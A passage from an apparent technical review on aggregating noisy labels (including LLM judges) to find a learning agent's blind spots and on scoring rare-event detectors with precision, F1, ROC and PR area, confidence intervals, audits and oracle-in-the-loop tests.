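*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) measured the overconfidence on 39 sets of human labels with known correct answers, from tasks that included recognising images and judging whether a comment was toxic. Dawid–Skene's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 13.6 percentage points, usually because it was too confident. Majority voting was underconfident by 12 points.

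Singer and colleagues also prove that the ideal Bayesian method is perfectly calibrated if the labels come from the model it assumes. The gap must therefore come from wrong assumptions or badly estimated error rates, and their study does not separate the two. None of the tasks involved an agent's blind spots, where the rarity of one class could make the problem better or worse.

#### When agreement misleads

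Language models used as judges are an extreme case of dependence, because they share training data and tend to fail on the same items. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which a method that assumes independence gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even though it uses the correct error rates for each judge. The method counts the judges' agreement as three pieces of evidence when it is only one.

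They also prove that adding judges does not always help. In one of their cases, every judge is right more often than wrong, but on some items most of the judges err together. A method that assumes the judges err independently misclassifies a fixed share of the items, even with infinitely many judges. Modeling this dependence leaves almost no errors in the same case, because how strongly the judges agree is a clue to the right answer.

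Their alternative, the Ising model, comes from the physics of magnets. For every pair of judges, it adds a number that measures how strongly their votes depend on each other, and these numbers can differ between the two classes. With six language models as judges, it was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumes independence. Accuracy rose from 82 to 90 per cent in judging whether a passage answered a question, from 72 to 79 per cent in detecting toxic comments, and from 61 to 68 per cent in checking summaries.

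The judges in these tests were all language models, and the method suits them better than it suits a driving agent's supervisors. Every judge rated every item, whereas one supervisor might have given forty labels on a state and another none. With six judges, the method must also estimate 43 parameters, compared with three for the pooled Dawid–Skene model. The tests used between 1,000 and 3,000 items, mostly from data where both classes were common. An agent's fifty known blind spots would be too few to estimate that many parameters.

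A simpler first step is to check whether labels on the same state agree more often when they come from the same drive than when they come from different drives. If they do, the labels are not independent. The developer can then merge each drive's labels into one, marked unacceptable if any of them was. This removes most of the dependence and loses little information, because the extra labels added little. The merged labels can still share one supervisor's mistakes, so the developer has to repeat the check, comparing labels from the same person with labels from different people.

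### Repairing the model

#### More than two groups

In the Catcher example with three kinds of state, a model with three groups could in principle find all three. The counting rule for mixtures would require at least five labels per state instead of three, and in practice the model would need many more. A person would also have to decide which groups are blind spots. The natural choice, the group most often labeled unacceptable, includes many safe states when the agent is undertrained.

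A third group helps only if its mismatch rate differs from the others, and in Catcher it may not. The fully trained agent and the optimal oracle disagree whenever a bad fruit falls, whether it is near or far, so safe states and blind spots on the right half could have almost the same mismatch rate. In that case, adding more groups would not separate them, but a different kind of feedback, such as corrections, might.

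#### A separate rate for each state

The beta-binomial model used for correlated judgements also suits blind spots with unequal error rates. It draws each blind spot's rate from a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b, which the method estimates from all the labels. If a is 1, the chance that a blind spot produces n acceptable labels in a row is

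$$P(n \text{ acceptable labels}\mid\text{blind spot})=\frac{b}{b+n}.$$

This falls much more slowly than the constant-rate formula, because a long run of acceptable labels could come from a blind spot where the agent rarely goes wrong. With b at 7/3, the average rate is 30 per cent, as in the first example of this section. Twenty acceptable labels then leave a 1.1 per cent chance of a blind spot, compared with 0.009 per cent under the constant-rate model. Bringing the chance below 0.1 per cent takes 257 acceptable labels instead of 14.

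Rhinehart and colleagues compared the two models in 9,000 simulated bird surveys. Both gave nearly unbiased estimates with enough visits, and the beta-binomial model needed fewer. But detecting that the rates differed took between 3 and 20 visits per site, so an agent with one or two labels on most of its states could not tell from those labels which model it needed.

The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Blind spots with an error rate close to zero produce almost no unacceptable labels, so their number cannot be determined from the labels. Two curves that fit the data equally well can differ near zero and give different blind-spot rates. The beta-binomial model is still the safer default because it at least allows for such blind spots.

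#### Checking the fit

Developers can test a noise model by using it to generate artificial labels and comparing them with the real ones. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) applies this test to five dentists' labels for tooth decay in about 4,000 X-rays and nearly 200 online workers' ratings of sentence pairs. In both data sets, Dawid–Skene predicted too many items with a middling number of positive votes. Models that let item difficulty vary came closer to the real pattern, though none fitted the online workers' ratings well.

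The same test would reveal the wrong split in the invented three-group example. The fitted model predicts that states in its "blind spot" group receive unacceptable labels around 38 per cent of the time, but with enough labels the observed rates cluster around 30 and 50 per cent. The developer can treat such a poor fit as a warning before deploying the agent, although a good fit does not prove that the groups represent what the developer thinks they do.

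#### A few verified labels

Singer and colleagues reduced the overconfidence of Dawid–Skene with temperature scaling, which needs some items with known answers. For two classes, it replaces the odds with

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T},$$

where T is a single number fitted to those items. A value of T above 1 pulls the probabilities towards 50 per cent. On the 39 sets of human labels, this cut the calibration error from 13.6 to 5.9 points.

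For rare blind spots, the method needs a small change, which is to apply the exponent only to the evidence from the labels and leave the odds from the blind-spot rate as they are. Without this change, setting T to 2 raises a probability of 0.009 per cent to 0.9 per cent, which is an improvement in the earlier example, but it also raises the probability for a state with no labels from a correct 10 per cent to 25 per cent.

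Known answers can also guide the algorithm. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the labels of two language models and uses 400 human annotations to set the starting values for the class rate and the confusion matrices. Good starting values alone would not have been enough in the three-group example, where the wrong split fits better than the right one and EM could return to it. Holding the verified states fixed at their true class in every round would help more, but only if there were enough of them to outweigh the others.

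The most direct use of verified labels is to correct the blind-spot rate, which the method got wrong with the varied oracle. Suppose the method flags 50 of 1,000 labelled states. The developers check all 50 and find 45 real blind spots. They also check a random 100 of the 950 states it did not flag, and find four more. Scaled up to all 950, that is about 38 missed blind spots, which puts the estimated true rate at 8.3 per cent instead of the method's 5. The 95 per cent range for the number missed is wide, from about 10 to 94, but the audit does not rely on assumptions about error rates or independence.

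Confirming that a state is safe takes more than another label, however, because somebody has to know which real situations look the same to the agent and judge its action in each. Developers could drive an ambulance up behind the car on a test track and see what it does, but they couldn't test for hazards that nobody has thought of.

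## Scoring a detector of rare events

Developers who have verified answers for a set of states can count the detector's hits and mistakes. Those counts are hard to turn into a score when blind spots are rare, because the usual measures change with the blind-spot rate even if the detector stays the same. A good score also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do well, so developers still have to test the agent by letting it act and ask for help.

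### Precision and F1 at low rates

A useless detector can have higher accuracy than a useful one. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of the blind spots and 10 per cent of the safe states (its false-alarm rate). If 5 per cent of states are blind spots, it classifies 89.5 per cent of states correctly, while a detector that never flags anything classifies 95 per cent correctly.

Accuracy can also stay the same while flags become less reliable as positive cases become rarer. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes a classifier that finds 60 per cent of the positive cases and wrongly flags 40 per cent of the negative ones. With ten cases of each kind, its accuracy and precision are both 0.6. With five positive and 15 negative cases, its accuracy is still 0.6, but its precision drops to 0.33.

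Precision depends on the detector's recall r, its false-alarm rate f and the blind-spot rate π:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The table applies this formula to the detector with 80 per cent recall and 10 per cent false alarms.

| Blind-spot rate | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | F1 if every state is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
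| 10% | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.895 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.899 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The detector separates blind spots from safe states equally well in every row. Its precision falls because there are more safe states to flag by mistake and fewer blind spots to find. To keep both recall and F1 at 0.8, it could flag 20 per cent of the safe states when half of all states are blind spots, but only about 1 per cent when 5 per cent are. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) describes the same pattern for detectors of faults and other anomalies. As anomalies become rarer, a detector must classify a larger share of normal cases correctly to reach a given F1.

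The last column shows how much of an F1 score requires no skill. A detector that flags every state has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

This is one reason F1 scores from the strict and lenient oracles are hard to compare. Suppose 40 per cent of states are blind spots under the strict oracle and 5 per cent under the lenient one. A detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate as before would have an F1 score of 0.82 under the strict oracle and 0.43 under the lenient one.

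The no-skill score could also change the interpretation of the strict-oracle results in Catcher, where corrections had an F1 of 0.478 on labelled states. Flagging everything would have scored higher if more than about 31 per cent of the scored states were blind spots. That is plausible, because bad fruits can fall anywhere on the right half of the screen and the strict oracle accepts only the best action. Reporting the flag-everything score next to each F1 would show which was higher.

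### Weighting states by visits

In their comparison of aggregation methods, Ramakrishnan and colleagues weighted each state by how often the agent's original policy visits it. If vᵢ is the number of visits to state i, weighted recall is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{blind spots found}}v_i}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{all blind spots}}v_i}.$$

Weighted precision divides the visits to the blind spots found by the visits to all flagged states. This weighting makes sense if all errors are about equally bad.

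Weighting recall by visits can hide a serious failure if errors in rarely visited blind spots are much worse. For example, if an agent has 20 blind spots, ten with 99 visits each and ten with one visit each, a detector that finds only the frequently visited ones has an ordinary recall of 50 per cent and a weighted recall of 99 per cent. If the agent has the same error rate per visit in all 20, but an error in a rarely visited blind spot is 1,000 times as bad, the detector covers only 9 per cent of the expected harm.

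A harm-weighted recall would replace vᵢ with vᵢ × qᵢ × cᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of visits in which the agent's action is unacceptable and cᵢ is the loss from each error. Developers will rarely know these numbers well, but they can report recall separately for blind spots that could kill somebody, so that good results on minor ones do not hide bad results on these.

The weights also reflect the behavior of an agent that never asks for help. The score therefore gives weight to states that a good detector would keep the agent out of, such as those underneath bad fruits in Catcher, and may give too little weight to the states the agent would visit instead.

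### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

F1 measures a detector's performance at a single threshold. A ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUC used earlier to measure how well a detector ranks states. A precision-recall (PR) curve plots precision against recall.

If blind spots become rarer but the distributions of scores for blind spots and for other cases stay the same, the ROC curve does not change, while the PR curve falls. Random scores give a ROC area of about 0.5 at any blind-spot rate, but a PR area about equal to that rate. Hermary and colleagues list ten benchmark settings in which the share of anomalies ranges from 0.19 per cent to 90 per cent. In the setting with 90 per cent anomalies, a PR area of 0.90 is no better than chance.

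#### When the two curves disagree

For a fixed set of test cases, a detector's ROC curve and precision-recall (PR) curve are computed from the same counts of hits and false alarms. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) proves that one detector's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere exactly when its PR curve does. At equal recall, both detectors have found the same number of positives, so the one with fewer false alarms has a lower false-alarm rate and higher precision.

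ROC area and PR area can rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases. One ranking of the cases has a ROC area of 0.813 and a PR area of 0.514, and the other has a ROC area of 0.875 and a PR area of 0.038. The first has the lower ROC area but puts over half of the positives near the top, so an agent that can ask about only a few states would do better with it.

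They also warn against joining points on a PR curve with straight lines. Suppose one threshold gives 5 hits and 5 false alarms, and the next gives 10 hits and 30 false alarms. Between them, each extra hit brings five false alarms, so at 7 hits there are 15 false alarms and the precision is 0.32. A straight line would give 0.40. In an extreme case with a single point at a recall of 0.02, the correct area under the curve was 0.031, but a straight line gave 0.50. A blind-spot detector is prone to this error if it gives many states the same score, because its curve then has few points, spaced far apart.

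#### The dispute over rare classes

Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend PR curves for rare classes because readers tend to misinterpret a low false-alarm rate. A rate of 1 per cent looks good on a ROC curve, but if 100 of 10,000 states are blind spots, it means 99 false alarms, about one for every blind spot. A PR curve directly shows the share of alarms that are correct.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that PR area is the better measure whenever one class is rare. For a blind spot with score t, let F(t) be the share of safe states that score higher and S(t) the share of all states that score higher. Averaging over the blind spots, they show that

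$$\text{ROC area}=1-\operatorname{mean}[F(t)],\qquad \text{PR area}=1-(1-\pi)\operatorname{mean}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{S(t)}\right].$$

S(t) is small for blind spots near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there reduce the PR area much more than false alarms further down. The ROC area weights all false alarms equally.

Correcting an error near the top of the ranking can raise the PR area far more than correcting one lower down. Suppose 50 of 1,000 states are blind spots, and the PR area is calculated as the average of the precision at each blind spot. If a safe state is ranked first and a blind spot second, swapping them raises the PR area by 0.01. If the 45th blind spot is ranked 501st, just below a safe state, swapping those two raises it by only 0.0000036, about 2,800 times less. Both swaps raise the ROC area by the same amount.

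McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend ROC area when missing a positive is especially harmful, and PR area when false alarms are the main concern, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. By this reasoning, ROC area suits an agent that must not miss ambulances, and PR area suits one whose supervisor can answer only a few questions an hour.

The same paper also finds that PR area favours groups in which positives are common. It simulated two groups, one with 5 per cent positives and the other with 1 per cent, and repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking. Choosing the changes by their effect on PR area improved the ranking in the first group and worsened it in the second. Choosing them by ROC area improved it in both. Tests on four real data sets gave mixed results where the groups had similar rates of positives, but the bias grew as the rates moved apart.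 For a driving agent, selecting detectors by PR area could improve detection of ambulances near hospitals, where they are common, and worsen it on country roads.

They found the claim about PR area in 424 papers. Of these, 167 cited no source for it and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The paper most often miscited appears to be Davis and Goadrich's, which favors PR curves for rare classes but does not say that the area under them is a better way to choose between models.

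#### Arguments since then

The disagreement has continued. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues that precision describes a test's result in a particular population more than it describes the model's quality. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling ROC area misleading. It also argues that PR area has no clear interpretation and mixes the quality of the ranking with the consequences of errors.

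*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects ROC area for problems where developers must limit the share of flags that are wrong. Its reason is that even a small false-alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones when negative cases greatly outnumber positive ones. *VAE-Inf* (2026) prefers PR area, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier, but also reports ROC area.

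These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. ROC area is better for comparing how well detectors rank states when blind-spot rates differ, as they do under the two oracles, although the blind spots themselves also differ there. Precision is necessary for predicting how many of a supervisor's answers will be wasted. A developer who has already chosen a threshold needs the precision and recall at that threshold more than the area under either curve.

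Neither area shows whether the threshold is well chosen. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* points out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, but doctors would then advise even the highest-risk patients against advanced surgery. Similarly, the Catcher detector with a ROC area of 0.96 and a poor reward had too high a threshold.

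*VAE-Inf* avoids comparing methods at unequal thresholds by making each one flag a share of cases equal to the share of positives. The blind-spot detector's rate-matched threshold is similar. But an agent would have to estimate the share of positives, which the benchmark supplies, so the resulting F1 scores may be higher than the agent could achieve.

### How few blind spots limit a test

If a detector finds 16 of 20 blind spots in a test, its recall is 0.8, but 20 cases can't determine its recall precisely. With p for the observed recall, n for the number of blind spots and z = 1.96, the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

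$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

This gives a range from about 0.58 to 0.92, so the detector might miss one blind spot in twelve or two in five.

The number of blind spots in the test matters more than the number of states. If 1 per cent of states are blind spots, developers need to draw about 2,000 states at random to get 20. Narrowing the confidence interval for recall to about five percentage points either side would take around 250 blind spots, or about 25,000 random states.

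Weighting by visits makes this problem worse, because a few states can dominate the score. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ², where vᵢ is the number of visits to blind spot i. In the example of ten blind spots with 99 visits each and ten with one each, this is about 10, so the 20 blind spots give an estimate of weighted recall only about as precise as ten equally visited ones would.

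Small tests can rarely show that one detector is better than another. Suppose two detectors face the same 20 blind spots, and the first finds 16 while the second finds 13. Both find 11 of them, only the first finds another five, and only the second finds another two. The evidence for a difference comes from these last seven. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to two would still occur 45 per cent of the time.

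Ramakrishnan and colleagues already knew where the blind spots were in their two games, so they did not have to find them by sampling. Their error bars for the aggregation tests show variation between repeated runs. Developers testing on a real road would face that variation and also uncertainty about which blind spots ended up in the test.

### Choosing which states to check

Developers can also use the audit described for the blind-spot rate to estimate precision and recall. The audit is a form of stratified sampling because it samples flagged and unflagged states separately. Suppose a detector flags 200 of 10,000 states, and the developers can check 600. A simple random sample would include only about 12 flagged states, so they could instead check 100 flagged states and 500 unflagged ones.

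If 40 of the 100 sampled flagged states are real blind spots, the estimated precision is 0.40, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.31 to 0.50. At that rate, all 200 flagged states would contain about 80 blind spots. If one of the 500 sampled unflagged states is a blind spot, all 9,800 unflagged states would contain about 20. The estimated recall is then 80/(80 + 20), or 0.80.

The recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on that single miss. With one blind spot found in 500 unflagged states, there could be anywhere from about one to 109 among all the unflagged states. Even if the figure of 80 were exact, recall could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.99. If the 500 had contained no blind spots, there could still be nearly 60 among all the unflagged states. Measuring recall therefore takes many checks of states that look safe, while measuring precision takes relatively few checks.

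Checking more of the unflagged states with scores just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, can reduce the uncertainty somewhat. An active sampling scheme gives each state a chance of selection, aᵢ, and updates it as answers come in. Each blind spot in the sample counts as 1/aᵢ blind spots to correct for the uneven selection, so one with a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts as 20.

This correction works only if every state has some chance of selection. A sample that excludes the states the detector scores as safest will miss its most confident mistakes. Very small chances are also a problem, because selecting a single blind spot that had a one-in-1,000 chance would add 1,000 to the estimated total. Reserving part of the budget for a random sample of low-scoring states is a sensible compromise.

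Sampling more blind spots than occur naturally also inflates precision unless the developers correct for it. In a test set of 50 blind spots and 50 safe states, the detector from the first example has a precision of 0.89, compared with 0.30 at a natural rate of 5 per cent. The same applies to PR area. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, prove that even the worst possible ranking has a PR area of

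$$1+\frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}.$$

Discarding negative cases until the share of positives rises from 1 to 50 per cent increases the minimum possible area under the precision-recall curve by about 0.3, even though the model hasn't changed. Boyd and colleagues propose subtracting the minimum and rescaling, so that the worst ranking always scores 0 and the best scores 1. This makes comparisons between data sets fairer, but doesn't completely remove the effect of class balance.

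In their example from a film database, a PR area of 0.4 is worse than random guessing for predicting gender, where about half the cases are positive, but reasonably high for predicting genre, where about 5 per cent are. Averages over tasks have the same weakness. One method's average over six tasks fell from 0.733 to 0.680 after the correction.

### When the test labels are wrong

Even a small error rate among the people who judge the test states can make an excellent detector look poor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 states are blind spots. The judges miss 20 of them and wrongly mark 1 per cent of the safe states, which adds 99 false blind spots. In total, they mark 179 states as blind spots, of which only 80 are real.

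A perfect detector would flag the 100 real blind spots and match the key on 80 of them. Its measured precision would be 0.80, its recall 0.45 and its F1 0.57. A detector that repeated all the judges' mistakes would score 1 on every measure. This could happen if the same supervisor, with the same blind spots, labelled both the training data and the test data.

ROC area is affected in a more predictable way. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon and colleagues (2015) study labels whose errors depend only on the true class. Let α be the share of states marked as blind spots that are really safe, and β the share of states marked safe that are really blind spots. Then

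$$\text{measured ROC area}-\tfrac12=(1-\alpha-\beta)\left(\text{true ROC area}-\tfrac12\right).$$

In the example, α is 0.55 and β is 0.002, so a perfect detector has a measured ROC area of 0.72. As long as α and β add up to less than 1, the noise shrinks the differences between detectors but doesn't change the detectors' ranking. With enough data, a developer could still choose the best one without knowing α or β.

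The assumption about the errors is a strong one for blind spots, because judges are more likely to miss blind spots where the agent rarely goes wrong, or hazards they can't recognise themselves. A detector that specialises in those cases would find more real blind spots but could have a lower measured score.

If developers know the judges' error rates, they can correct the measured precision. Let m be the share of flagged states that the judges mark as blind spots, d the share of real blind spots they miss, and e the share of safe states they wrongly mark. Then

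$$\text{true precision}=\frac{m-e}{1-d-e}.$$

With d at 20 per cent and e at 1 per cent, a measured precision of 0.50 becomes 0.62. This assumes the judges make errors at the same rates in flagged states as elsewhere.

The same correction is much less reliable for unflagged states. If one in 1,000 of them is a blind spot, the judges would mark about 1.08 per cent, nearly all by mistake. Misjudging e by a tenth of a percentage point would more than double the estimated number of missed blind spots or reduce it almost to zero. A second person with different experience could remove many of these mistakes with little extra effort by rechecking every unflagged state the first person marked. They would also need to recheck a sample of the unmarked states to find blind spots the first person missed.

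Developers should not score the detector against the Dawid–Skene verdicts, because it learned from them. In one of the Catcher experiments, fewer than half of those verdicts were correct, yet a detector that reproduced them exactly would have scored perfectly against them.

### Letting the agent ask for help

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested their detectors with an oracle in the loop, letting the agent play and ask the oracle for the best action in every state the detector flagged. They recorded the agent's reward and the share of steps in which it asked. The table gives their results for Flappy Bird.

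| Agent | Strict oracle, reward | Strict oracle, queries | Lenient oracle, reward | Lenient oracle, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |
| Demonstrations with review | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |
| Demonstrations without review | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |

With a lenient oracle, the agent trained on corrections closed 58 per cent of the gap in reward between never asking and always asking, while asking in 14 per cent of its steps. The agent trained on demonstrations without review asked more often and earned less reward. Training on corrections is better than always asking if each additional percentage point of queries is as bad as losing more than about 1.6 points of reward.

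With reviewed demonstrations, the agent's reward was 57 points lower than when it never asked for help. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that the review marked the opening states as safe, so the agent did not ask there and flew high near copper pipes. But an agent that never asks also flies high, so this explains why the reward was poor but not why it was lower than never asking. Occasional help may have left the bird in a worse position when the agent returned to its own policy, or the difference may be due to chance.

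The table has no error bars, so it is hard to tell which differences are real. The two agents that never ask should do equally well under either oracle, and their rewards differ by only 2.6 points. That difference reflects chance in the game, but not the effects of collecting new labels and training a new detector. With a strict oracle, Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe the three types of feedback as performing similarly, although their rewards differ by up to 51 points. By that standard, the 57-point shortfall of reviewed demonstrations and the 61-point advantage of corrections over unreviewed demonstrations are not clearly meaningful either.

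#### What reward and query rate add to F1

F1 scores the detector's prediction for each state separately, but while the agent is acting, one query can change every state that follows. In Catcher, early queries kept the agent away from blind spots that the detector might have missed, so the agent could earn a good reward despite a low F1 score.

The query rate measures the supervisor's workload better than precision does. Precision without visit weights counts each flagged state once, even though the agent might enter one a thousand times and another never. A single false alarm in a state the agent visits often can cause more needless queries than hundreds of false alarms in states it rarely enters.

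Reward is an imperfect measure too, because it depends on the penalties the game's designers chose and on where each game starts. Average reward can also hide rare disasters. If one game in 1,000 ends with an extra loss of 10,000 points, the average falls by only 10, which would be easy to overlook in the Flappy Bird results. Developers should report the worst outcomes as well as the average. They cannot let the agent crash on real roads to measure its reward, so they would have to test it in a simulator that includes the hazard, on a closed track, or with a supervisor ready to take over.

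#### Detecting a robot's failure in time

Recent work on robots also scores how early a detector raises the alarm. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) describes a failure detector for robots controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The detector uses the model's internal features to score the likelihood of failure as the robot works. The researchers trained it on successful and failed attempts, tested it on tasks it had not seen, and compared detectors by ROC area and by the trade-off between accuracy and detection time. They set the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses held-back attempts to limit the rate of false alarms.

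An alarm that sounds after a robot has dropped a glass may count as a correct detection, but it is too late to prevent the damage. A blind-spot detector is also too late if it flags only the state directly under a bad fruit, where the paddle can no longer move away. The detector's evaluation should therefore record how many steps remain between its first query and the oracle's last chance to prevent the error.

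The false alarm rate can also be much higher when measured over whole attempts than over single states. If a detector wrongly fires in 1 per cent of safe steps, independently each time, it will interrupt 87 per cent of safe attempts that last 200 steps. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so the share would probably be lower, but developers can only find out by counting attempts as well as states.
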